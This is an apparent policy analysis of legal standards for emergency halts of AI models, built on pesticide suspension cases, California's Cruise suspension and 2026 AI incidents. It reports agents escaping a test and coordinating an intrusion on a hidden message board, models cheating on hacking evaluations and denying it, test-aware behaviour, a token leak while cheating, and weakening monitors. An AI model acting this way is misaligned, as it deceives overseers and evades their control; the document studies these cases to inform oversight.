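Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, a company needs a registration, a kind of licence, to sell a pesticide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can cancel the registration if the risks outweigh the benefits, but the company can demand a formal hearing and keep selling in the meantime. The suspension rules, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, give EPA two ways to stop sales sooner.

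Ordinary suspension requires an imminent hazard, which the U.S. Code (2008) defines as a situation in which continued use of the product during the cancellation proceeding "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects". EPA sends the company its findings, and the company has five days to request a hearing, which must begin within five days of the request. After the evidence closes, the presiding officer has ten days to recommend a decision. The head of EPA then has seven days to decide, and the product stays on the market until that decision.

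An emergency suspension takes effect before EPA notifies the company, and it continues during the hearing. To order one, EPA must find both an imminent hazard and an emergency that leaves no time for a suspension hearing. The act doesn't define "emergency", so the courts had to define it.

The deadlines for ordinary suspension add up to 27 days, yet EPA assumes the process takes about four months. The presentation of evidence is the only stage without a deadline, and it presumably takes up the rest of the time. An AI statute that adopted this timetable should set a deadline for that stage too.

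### The 1979 suspension of 2,4,5-T

EPA first used the emergency power on February 28, 1979, when it suspended use of the herbicide 2,4,5-T in forests, pastures and rights-of-way. It also suspended a related product, Silvex, for these and several other uses. EPA believed that spraying was causing miscarriages.

Part of the evidence came from animal studies, in which TCDD, a contaminant in both herbicides, harmed monkey fetuses and newborn rats at extremely low doses. The new evidence was a study known as Alsea II. Researchers at Colorado State University used hospital records from 1972 to 1977 to compare miscarriage rates in a sprayed part of western Oregon and an area in the east of the state. They found a higher rate in the sprayed area, with a peak in June, and a correlation with spraying two or three months earlier. They warned in their report that correlation does not necessarily mean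 causation.

EPA received the study about a month before the March spraying season. A suspension hearing would have taken three and a half to four months, and most of the spring spraying would have been over by then.

Dow Chemical, the main manufacturer, and 20 other plaintiffs asked a federal court in Michigan to stay EPA's emergency suspension orders. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, Judge Harvey (1979) compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order, which a court can issue while it prepares to hear a request for a longer injunction. He held that an emergency exists if serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would realistically take. He considered the seriousness, immediacy and probability of the harm, the benefits of continued use during the hearing, and the information EPA had when it acted. The Justice Department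 later cited his decision in a brief that used the same period to define an emergency.

The short period made EPA's task harder in one respect, because the agency had to show that harm was likely within months. But it also reduced the benefits of continued use that weighed against that harm. Growers would lose only one season's use, and they had other herbicides. A developer contesting a brief halt would also have smaller benefits to cite, since the public loses less when a model is unavailable for three weeks than for a year.

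The study had counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and Dow argued that doctors in the sprayed area might hospitalise more patients. Dow's experts also disputed the statistics and attributed the apparent link to an unusual number of cases in a single month, June 1976. Harvey thought some of these criticisms raised serious questions, but he could set the orders aside only for a clear error of judgment. He refused the stay "with great reluctance" and wrote that he would not have issued the orders himself on that evidence. *Dow* is therefore much stronger authority on how to measure an emergency than on whether 2,4,5-T was one.

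The case for suspending Silvex was even weaker. No one had studied miscarriages among women exposed to it, so EPA relied on its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T and on the animal tests. EPA also expected growers to switch to Silvex if it suspended only 2,4,5-T. Harvey found "minimal evidence" for the Silvex order but upheld it. Officials could use the same reasoning to extend a halt from one AI model to a closely related one, although they could often test the second model directly.

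### Dinoseb and DCPA

EPA lost a later case partly because it had time to hold a hearing. In October 1986, it issued an emergency suspension of dinoseb, a herbicide that studies had linked to birth defects and male sterility. Farmers in the Pacific Northwest sued, saying they had no substitute. In *Love v. Thomas* (Kozinski, 1988), the appeals court agreed that the order was arbitrary as applied to their crops. The farmers would not spray again until March or April, about six months later, and EPA had estimated that a suspension hearing would take four months. EPA had also failed to examine the economic effects on the region, which the farmers put at $39.2 million in lost crops.

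Kozinski added that the EPA does not always have to study every region before acting on an imminent threat to health. But the decision would help a developer if its model was due for release in six months, the agency could hold a hearing within two months, and no one was at risk before the release.

EPA did not use the emergency power again until August 2024, when it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. In 2013 it had asked the only manufacturer, AMVAC, for safety studies. According to EPA (2024), a crucial thyroid study was due in January 2016 and arrived in August 2022. EPA published its risk assessment in May 2023 and warned the public in April 2024.

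EPA's *Pesticides; Emergency Order Suspending the Registrations of All Pesticide Products* (2024) relied chiefly on that study. Fetal rats had disrupted thyroid hormones at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of the mother's body weight, while the mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. EPA estimated that some workers were receiving up to 2.42 milligrams. In people, such disruption can permanently impair a child's brain development. Of the 39 ways of handling the product that EPA examined, 37 exceeded its level of concern even with the best available protective measures.

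EPA found an imminent hazard because the risks would outweigh the benefits during the 18 months or more that a cancellation hearing would take. It also found an emergency because the risks would outweigh the benefits even during the four months needed for a suspension hearing. Some growers of bok choy, kale and similar crops could lose up to 20% of their revenue, but EPA expected almost no effect on consumers.

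AMVAC had already voluntarily stopped selling the product. EPA replied that it could not enforce the halt, that AMVAC could resume sales at any time, and that growers still had stocks. An AI company's voluntary pause might not prevent an emergency finding either, especially if officials could not verify the pause or other people had the weights.

The emergency finding is harder to justify because it came nearly 15 months after EPA's own assessment, enough time to complete several suspension hearings. EPA's best argument is that the test concerns future harm. Growers used DCPA all year, so more fetuses would be at risk during the next four months, however long EPA had already waited. Year-round use also distinguishes DCPA from dinoseb, which the northwestern farmers would not use over the winter. No court ruled on this argument, because AMVAC gave up its registrations and EPA made the cancellation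 final in October 2024.

### "May", "likely" and "reasonably expected"

Other laws use different wording, which changes what the government has to prove. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which covers hazardous waste, lets EPA sue or issue orders when waste "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Endangerment means a threat of harm, and "may" means that EPA has to show only a possible threat. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court interpreted the same words in another part of the act and held that the threat must exist now, although its effects may come later. Drums leaking above a town's water supply could qualify even if no one would fall ill for 20 years. The FRONTIER Act's "present or impending catastrophic risk" is closer to this wording than to the pesticide law's.

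The Mine Safety and Health Act (a different law from the surface mining act in *Hodel*) defines an imminent danger as a condition or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before someone can correct it. The relevant period is the time needed to correct the danger, regardless of how long a hearing would take. An inspector who finds such a danger must order miners out of the affected area until the danger is gone. In a 1974 case involving Freeman Coal, the federal appeals court in Chicago applied the same definition from an earlier act. It counted a danger as imminent if a reasonable inspector would think it could cause an accident at any moment, even if not immediately.

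Suppose experts estimate a 5% chance that thieves will steal a dangerous model within four months and use it to kill many people. A government that had to prove this harm was "likely" would probably fail, though courts haven't attached a percentage to the word. Under "may", evidence of the model's ability and a plausible route to theft could be enough. "Could reasonably be expected" falls between the two. The government would rely on a security inspector's judgment of the conditions, such as unencrypted weights and repeated break-in attempts, and wouldn't have to predict when a thief would succeed.

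A standard of "likely" harm suits pesticides better than rare catastrophes. When thousands of people work in treated fields, some will probably be harmed even if each person's risk is small. An attack with a stolen AI model may be unlikely in any given month but still be the main reason for having an emergency power.

### California's suspension of Cruise

In October 2023, California halted a deployed AI system, Cruise's driverless taxis, without a prior hearing. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was running the taxis in San Francisco under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

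According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), another vehicle struck a pedestrian on the night of October 2, and she fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour.

Cruise met state officials the next day. The DMV says that the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the later movement from another agency. It received the full footage on October 13 and suspended Cruise's permits on October 24.

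In its order on the permit to carry the public, the DMV relied on rules covering vehicles that are "not safe for the public's operation" and companies that misrepresent safety information. In a separate order on driverless testing, California DMV (2023) cited a rule that requires immediate suspension when a company's practice makes it necessary "for the safety of persons on a public road". None of these rules specifies how soon harm must be likely to occur.

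That difference probably mattered, because the DMV had evidence from one unusual collision and concluded only that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved. It extended that concern to the test fleet, although the car in the collision was operating under the other permit. Harvey's test would have required the DMV to show that serious harm was substantially likely before a hearing could finish, which would have been difficult because such collisions are rare. But waiting for a second injury would have been a poor way to find out whether the software had a general flaw.

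The order was narrower than a full shutdown. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, according to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). An equivalent order for an AI agent would let it continue only if a person approved each action. Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the passenger permit, and the DMV had to hold it within 21 days of the request. Cruise had 60 days to request a hearing on the testing permit. A request would not pause either suspension, and both would last until Cruise showed it had corrected the problems.

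Cruise disputed the charge of concealment and said it had shared the full video, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023). Fortune (2024) reported that an outside review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel found Cruise had meant to play the whole video at its meetings with officials, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. The review also found that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging at those meetings. Cruise acknowledged that more than 100 employees had known about it beforehand. The review did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

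Carscoops reported that nine senior figures left Cruise, including chief executive Kyle Vogt, and that the company cut 24% of its workforce. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise later agreed to pay $500,000 and entered a deferred prosecution agreement over a false crash report to federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

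An AI statute could also make withholding safety information a ground for a halt, because officials can't judge a danger that a company hides from them. But before a hearing, officials may not be able to tell whether the company is deceiving them or just has a bad connection. The statute should therefore allow a halt only when the missing information concerns a serious hazard, and should give the company a day or so to supply it if it is safe to wait.

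### Three possible standards for AI

These laws suggest three standards for halting a model without a prior hearing:

- Hearing standard, from the pesticide law: continued training, use or deployment is likely to cause serious harm within 30 days, the maximum time for a hearing, and the risk outweighs the benefits of continuing.
- Endangerment standard, from the hazardous waste act: the model may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to human life.
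- Repair standard, from the mine safety act: a flaw in the model, its safeguards or its security could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the developer can correct it.

Some dangers build slowly. In one hypothetical case, an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and its weights are on poorly protected servers. Nobody knows of a plot to steal the weights, and securing the servers will take six months.

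The hearing standard would not allow an immediate halt, because theft and an attack within 30 days are unlikely. That is acceptable if the agency can order better security after a hearing, but if the theft happened on the tenth day, the standard would have prevented a halt that was needed. The endangerment standard would allow a halt, but it would also allow too many others across the industry, since almost any highly capable model on imperfectly secured servers "may" endanger life. Under the repair standard, officials would have a good case if inspectors had found a serious security gap, but a weak one if they knew only what the model could do.

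Suppose an AI agent has escaped from a test and entered a hospital's network, where it could disable equipment within three hours. The developer says it can cut the agent off in one hour.

The hearing and endangerment standards would both allow an immediate order. The repair standard might not, because the developer could argue that it will correct the problem before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September is a good reason not to accept such a promise without proof. The repair standard would also allow orders too readily for flaws that no one knows how to fix. If every model's safeguards have some weakness that a determined user can find, the repair period never ends, and officials could treat almost any harmful jailbreak as an imminent danger.

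The hearing standard is the best basis for a halt without a prior hearing, but slower dangers need a second procedure. For those, Congress could let the agency use the endangerment standard only after notice and a hearing. Congress should also write the 30-day limit into the statute. Otherwise, an agency that took a year to hold hearings could treat any danger expected within that year as an emergency. For threats of mass death, Congress could replace "likely" with "reasonably expected", so that officials would not have to show that a rare catastrophe will probably happen within the month.

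## What evidence should be enough to stop a model

A hazard standard sets how serious and how near a danger must be. Officials also need a standard of proof, which sets how sure they must be of the facts. An inspector can be almost certain that a dangerous model's weights are on an unprotected server and still think theft this month is unlikely. The standard of proof applies to the inspector's facts, and the hazard standard determines whether those facts justify a halt.

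### Observed incidents

An incident is usually the strongest evidence, because it shows that a model had a dangerous ability, used it, and got past its controls. After the Hugging Face intrusion, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents collaborated on the board and about 700 joined the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

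Officials can often confirm an intrusion from logs within hours, but establishing its cause takes longer. For example, OpenAI disclosed an intrusion on July 21, and METR published its findings on August 26.

The cause of an incident affects what an order should stop. In the summer of 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system. A news story reprinted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office traces the model's internet access to a mistake by an independent testing company. An official who knew this might close the test environment first and decide about the model later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that retrospective testing suggests the safeguards on the company's public models would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, the incident was a good reason to stop that kind of test but a weak reason to withdraw a public model. This is OpenAI's own assessment,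 so an official should ask to see the tests.

Officials can also blame the wrong company. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website. Condon reported that OpenAI had not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of impact on its site. Officials would need account records or network logs connecting the agents to OpenAI before ordering a halt.

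### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a particular harmful thing, such as break into a well-defended network. It can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but it doesn't show that anyone will use the ability.

OpenAI's testing of Astra shows how long a firm answer can take. On August 7, after a few days of tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal.

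Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again far outperformed its predecessor. In separate expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level on September 1. Even with full access to its own model, it had needed 25 days to confirm its suspicion.

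Outside evaluators have less access. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September summary and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In November, METR (2026) published what it had observed in an early version of Mythos 5.2 on September 23. An agency that wants a result within days needs evaluators who already have access and have prepared their tests.

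Cheating can make a model's test scores too high. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five frontier models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A test can also miss a danger. Three days before the June order, METR (2026) reported that it had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 (the report a developer publishes on a model's testing), the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,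 cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Until someone measures that effect, a clean audit is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Some results are borderline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic made this judgment "with some uncertainty".

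Whether to halt a model should depend on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. In the announcement confirming Astra's Critical level, OpenAI also concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. An official who disagreed with that conclusion would need evidence about the safeguards, in addition to evidence of the capability.

### Safeguard bypasses

A bypass shows that users can get help the developer meant to block. An evaluator who has the exact prompts can usually confirm it within hours by repeating the attack.

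However, a bypass alone is weak evidence for a halt. In December 2025 the UK government reported, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that every system the AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested could be bypassed in some way. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, did rise from minutes to several hours between model generations. To justify a halt, officials should have to show that the bypass works on many harmful requests, that attackers could find and use it, and that the answers would really help them.

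The main factual dispute in June was whether the answers added anything to what other models offered. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) would require the government to show that a capability is not already available in open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts a US model. That would prevent some pointless shutdowns, but it goes too far if the US model makes the same attack much cheaper or easier. A better rule would require evidence that the model gives attackers a substantial advantage over the alternatives.

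Maldonado also proposes a standard severity scale for jailbreaks, similar to the one for software flaws. OpenAI says it is working on a common rating system with industry partners. With an agreed scale, a statute could specify how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a halt. Officials should also repeat the jailbreak on the day they sign the order, because the developer may have blocked it since the first report.

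### Stolen or exposed weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Investigators who obtain the stolen copy can compare it with the original almost immediately, but if they have only network logs, they may need weeks to work out what data left the network. A routine backup can look like a theft, and a rival model trained on the original's answers can resemble a stolen copy.

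A leaked key is weaker evidence for a halt order than a theft. TechSpot reported in September that an internal OpenAI model had published a researcher's GitHub token, a key to an online code store, while trying to cheat on a mathematics task. Such a leak shows that outsiders may have had access, but an official would still have to find out what the key opened and whether anyone used it.

Theft is also a poor reason to take the hosted model offline, because the thief's copy would keep running. It is a better reason to order the developer to secure the remaining checkpoints, or to stop training a more capable successor on the same network until the developer finds the security flaw.

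### Insider reports

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not disclosed. Jackson and Ford wrote that a team inside OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and that this was one of several chances the company missed to catch the activity. Someone who reported this could have warned officials weeks before the July disclosure. California's frontier AI law now protects whistleblowers, according to a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

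A useful insider report identifies a log, test or document that an official with power to demand records could check within a day. But the insider may have seen only part of the project, have outdated information, or hold a grudge. Public alarm is even weaker evidence. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that former researchers issued warnings and several people resigned before OpenAI discussed a wider pause in September. These events show that informed people were worried, but an official would need the facts behind the worry. An insider's report should start an inquiry, and officials should confirm it from records before they issue an order, especially if the source must stay secret.

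### Forecasts from training trends

A forecast uses earlier models, or early results from a training run, to predict what a model will be able to do. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a Bloomberg brief. In February 2026, it deployed the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The assumption proved reasonable, although OpenAI applied the label itself and may have done so as a precaution.

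Researchers can calculate a forecast in hours, but they can check it only once the model exists. Trends can also break. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limit of its analysis that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A forecast is a good reason to schedule extra tests during training and to improve security in advance, but it should not justify a halt by itself, because the model does not exist yet and the developer cannot disprove the forecast.

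### How much one positive test proves

Officials can easily overestimate what a positive result means when dangerous models are rare. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 models, of which 2%, or 20, are dangerous. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It therefore flags 18 dangerous models and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous, or about 15.5%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

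P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.155

Before the test, the probability that the model is dangerous is 2% (the prior). The flag raises that probability almost eightfold, but the model is still probably safe.

Suppose a second team tests the 116 flagged models with an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first test's. On average, it flags 16.2 of the 18 dangerous models and 9.8 of the 98 safe ones, so a model that fails both tests has about a 62% chance of being dangerous. If the second test clears the model, the probability falls back to 2%, because the two results cancel out.

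The second test adds much less if it shares the first one's flaws. If both teams use the same misleading questions, the second test might repeat half of the first's false alarms. Then 49 safe models would fail both tests, and the probability that a model failing both is dangerous would be only about 25%. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied so heavily on Anthropic's data that an official could not count it and Anthropic's own result as two independent tests.

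The government's testing has a similar weakness. Under the June 2 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark for hacking ability and decides which models meet it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch errors, and recommends assessors from federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money.

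A more accurate test also helps. LawAI drafted a clause to delay an export rule until compliance was cheap. The clause would require an automated test with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each. At exactly those rates, one flag would raise a prior probability of 2% to about 67%.

The prior probability that a model is dangerous matters just as much, and nobody knows it for AI models. A recent incident should raise it. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents during hacking tests. If other evidence had put the chance of danger at 20%, one flag from the original test would raise it to about 69%. An agency should record what it believed before the test, and why, so that a judge can see how much of its case depends on the result.

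### Which grade of proof fits which order

US law has several grades of proof, which courts describe in words and generally do not convert into percentages.

| Grade | What it requires | Familiar use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest a problem, more than a hunch | A brief police stop |
| Probable cause | Facts that give a claim a fair probability of being true | A search warrant |
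| Substantial evidence | Enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the conclusion | A court's review of an agency's findings |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil lawsuits |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Indefinite commitment to a psychiatric hospital |

Unlike the other standards, substantial evidence is a test that a court uses to review a decision an agency has already made. The court can uphold a finding that the judge would not have made. ARI's blueprint would have a court apply this test to a 72-hour order. A statute that adopted it would still have to specify how sure the official must be when signing the order.

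Reasonable suspicion should be enough for officials to demand logs, order a company to preserve evidence or send in an evaluator. That standard is too weak for a halt, because a known bypass or a single alarming score would often meet it. In the example above, the flagged model has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous, which would justify a second test.

Probable cause is the best standard for a first order. It requires facts that an official can write down and a judge can examine later, but officials can meet it before the investigation is complete. It also has a precedent, since the seizures that the Supreme Court upheld in *Ewing* required a finding of probable cause. Meeting this higher standard need not take long in a real emergency. For example, logs showing that an agent has reached an outside network would normally be enough.

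The words "cannot rule out" in OpenAI's August 7 announcement would not amount to probable cause, because a developer could say the same of many models. The test results and expert assessments behind them might establish probable cause that Astra had the capability, but an official would still need facts about its security or safeguards.

To continue the halt after a hearing, the government should have to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. By then the developer has replied and a second evaluator has had time to work. Requiring clear and convincing evidence would end most halts whether or not the danger was real, because evaluators of frontier models often report only that something is "likely" or "unlikely", and their evidence would rarely meet that standard. A developer might still ask for it, since a long halt can ruin a product. The higher standard suits measures that nobody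 can undo, such as erasing weights. The right standard also depends on how much harm would come from wrongly continuing a halt or wrongly ending one.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) instead proposes requiring a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government can suspend a public model, and new evidence to renew the order after 30 days. The written finding is a good idea, but requiring ongoing harm would stop officials from acting on a test result before anyone is hurt. Requiring new evidence could also end a justified halt when nothing has changed, e.g. if the developer still has not repaired its safeguards. A fresh finding based on the current evidence would be enough for renewal.

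### Evidence against a model in training

A model in training has no outside users, so any harm must come through the developer's own use of it, theft of a checkpoint, or loss of containment, in which the model acts outside the environment built to hold it. A capability test shows how serious the harm could be. To halt training, an official should also have evidence of at least one of these routes to harm.

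For internal use, access lists and job logs provide the evidence. They show which employees and agents can run the latest checkpoint, what tools and permissions they have, and what they have done with the model. In August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. A regulator could ask for the same sort of list and halt only the jobs that fail to meet security requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, regardless of release plans.

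To stop a model over theft of its weights, an official needs evidence about security, such as unencrypted checkpoints, stolen passwords or an unexplained transfer of data. A high score on a hacking test makes the weights more attractive to steal but doesn't measure how well the company guards them.

Network records and monitoring alerts are the best evidence that containment has failed. In September they would have shown OpenAI's research model contacting an outside chatbot. Tests can also give some warning. OpenAI simulated the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion and added bait targets. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but Astra may have avoided the targets because it recognised them as bait.

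Such tests can cause harm themselves. During a hacking evaluation at AISI, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests and, by October 1, could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An agency that relies on one evaluator could lose its source of evidence during such a pause.

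Evidence about a training run also goes out of date quickly. A test on a three-week-old checkpoint may understate what the current one can do, and engineers may have already closed the network gap that led to a containment failure. An order should therefore identify the checkpoint and the date of each test.

### Whether missing evidence should count against the developer

Much of the evidence about internal use and containment comes from monitors, which are often AI models that read an agent's actions and its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's finding that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Because a monitor that misses an escape produces a clean log, a clean log is now weaker evidence that no escape occurred.

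There is a good argument for counting such gaps against the developer, which built the model, controls the records and can afford better monitoring. If gaps helped the developer, it would have a reason to keep poor records. US courts can already let a jury infer that evidence was unfavourable to the party that deliberately destroyed it, and drug companies have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself in August, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out a danger.

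Opponents of halting a model on doubt alone argue that nobody can prove a frontier model harmless. Even METR's hardest tasks could not establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities. If doubt were enough, officials could halt any leading model and choose which company to target. They would also have less reason to investigate. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with government evaluators if disclosures can trigger enforcement. Penalising companies for gaps in what they disclose might not solve this, since they could still share only their favourable results.

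How officials treat missing evidence should depend on why it is missing. If a developer deletes logs, refuses access or switches off a monitor, officials should be able to assume that the missing records would have hurt its case. That assumption, together with other evidence, could support a first order, which the developer could answer by producing the records. At the later hearing, the government should need more than the missing records, because it will have had time to demand them and run its own tests.

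If no current method can supply the missing evidence, one developer should not lose its model over a problem the whole industry shares. Congress could instead require every developer to keep a model off the internet during training when monitors cannot reliably follow what it does. Congress would also need to set clear duties for developers to keep records and hand them over. After the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called voluntary reports from AI companies "insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal use. With those duties in force, officials could more easily tell whether a developer had hidden the evidence or never had it.

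## Weighing a mistaken halt against a late one

Whatever standard of proof a statute sets, officials will sometimes halt a safe model and sometimes act too late on a dangerous one. Requiring more proof means fewer mistaken halts and more late ones. How much proof officials should wait for depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

Let p be the probability of a catastrophe during the review period if nobody intervenes, and L the loss it would cause. Let r be the share of that loss a halt would avert, and C the cost of halting for the same period. On cost alone, a halt is worth ordering when

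p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C / (r × L).

### Worked thresholds

If halting a widely used model costs $50 million a day, a 45-day halt, the longest provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost $2.25 billion. The bill classifies property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic. Even if the halt were certain to prevent a $1 billion loss, it would cost more than twice what it saved.

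The bill's other threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Federal agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. At that value, 50 deaths would count as about $650 million, which is also less than the cost of the halt. Many people would object to that comparison, and Congress can give lives more weight.

The table shows how high p must be for larger losses, shorter orders and partial restrictions. It assumes that a full halt averts 80% of the loss. A partial restriction, such as blocking only the model's hacking abilities, costs $5 million a day and averts 60%.

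| Order | Cost | L = $1 billion | L = $10 billion | L = $100 billion | L = $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt, 45 days | $2.25 billion | Never | 28% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Full halt, 7 days | $350 million | 44% | 4.4% | 0.44% | 0.044% |
| Partial, 45 days | $225 million | 38% | 3.8% | 0.38% | 0.038% |
| Partial, 7 days | $35 million | 5.8% | 0.58% | 0.058% | 0.0058% |

If the danger is the same every day, a one-week order is about as hard to justify as a 45-day order, though it looks much easier. A catastrophe is less likely within a week than within 45 days, so the expected loss and the cost both grow with the length of the halt. A short order has an advantage if the danger is concentrated in the next few days, or if officials will learn something during the week that might let them end the halt.

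The value of r is easy to overestimate. A halt averts little if attackers can get the same help from another model. It may also only postpone an attack, because an attacker can wait 45 days for the model to return. A halt averts the harm for good only if someone uses the time to repair the safeguards, patch the likely targets or secure the weights. If r is only 5%, p must be 70% to justify a one-week full halt against a $10 billion loss, compared with 4.4% in the table.

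Another part of the House bill requires a similar comparison. It treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, outside verifiers would use this test in their assessments. The Secretary's emergency orders, however, depend on the risk alone. Congress could require the Secretary to estimate the losses a halt would cause in the written finding for a final order, when there is time.

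### What the June outage cost

The figure of $50 million a day is an assumption, and the June outage is the best available check on it. Anthropic's share prospectus lists the order among government actions that could cause "significant reputational harm". But Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters story, gives no figure for lost revenue.

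Anthropic's total revenue sets an upper limit on its lost sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter, or $127 million a day, and $2.3 billion over the 18 days. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. That averages about $90 million a day, which is lower than the second-quarter rate because the company was growing so quickly.

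The actual loss was probably much smaller, since the order covered only two models and Fable had been available for three days. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that subscribers would have Fable at no extra cost until June 22, so Anthropic lost no usage fees from them during the first ten days of the outage. Customers who paid by usage could switch to Anthropic's Opus model, which cost half as much for the same amount of output.

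If the two models would have brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue, and all that work moved to Opus at half price, the company lost about $6 million a day, or $115 million in total. If they would have brought in 25% and none of the work moved, it lost about $32 million a day, or $570 million in total. Both percentages are guesses, but even at 25% the daily loss is well below $50 million.

One outside forecast, FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), supports a low figure. It compared estimates from before and during the outage. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the low end of the range for the company's value after a share listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. It recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. An official who excludes lost share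 value from L, as the FRONTIER Act does, should exclude it from C as well.

Anthropic's later growth is weaker evidence. Its annualized revenue was $47 billion in mid-May and passed $65 billion by the end of July. But Dujmovic points out in *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* that two readings taken that far apart cannot isolate the effect of the outage.

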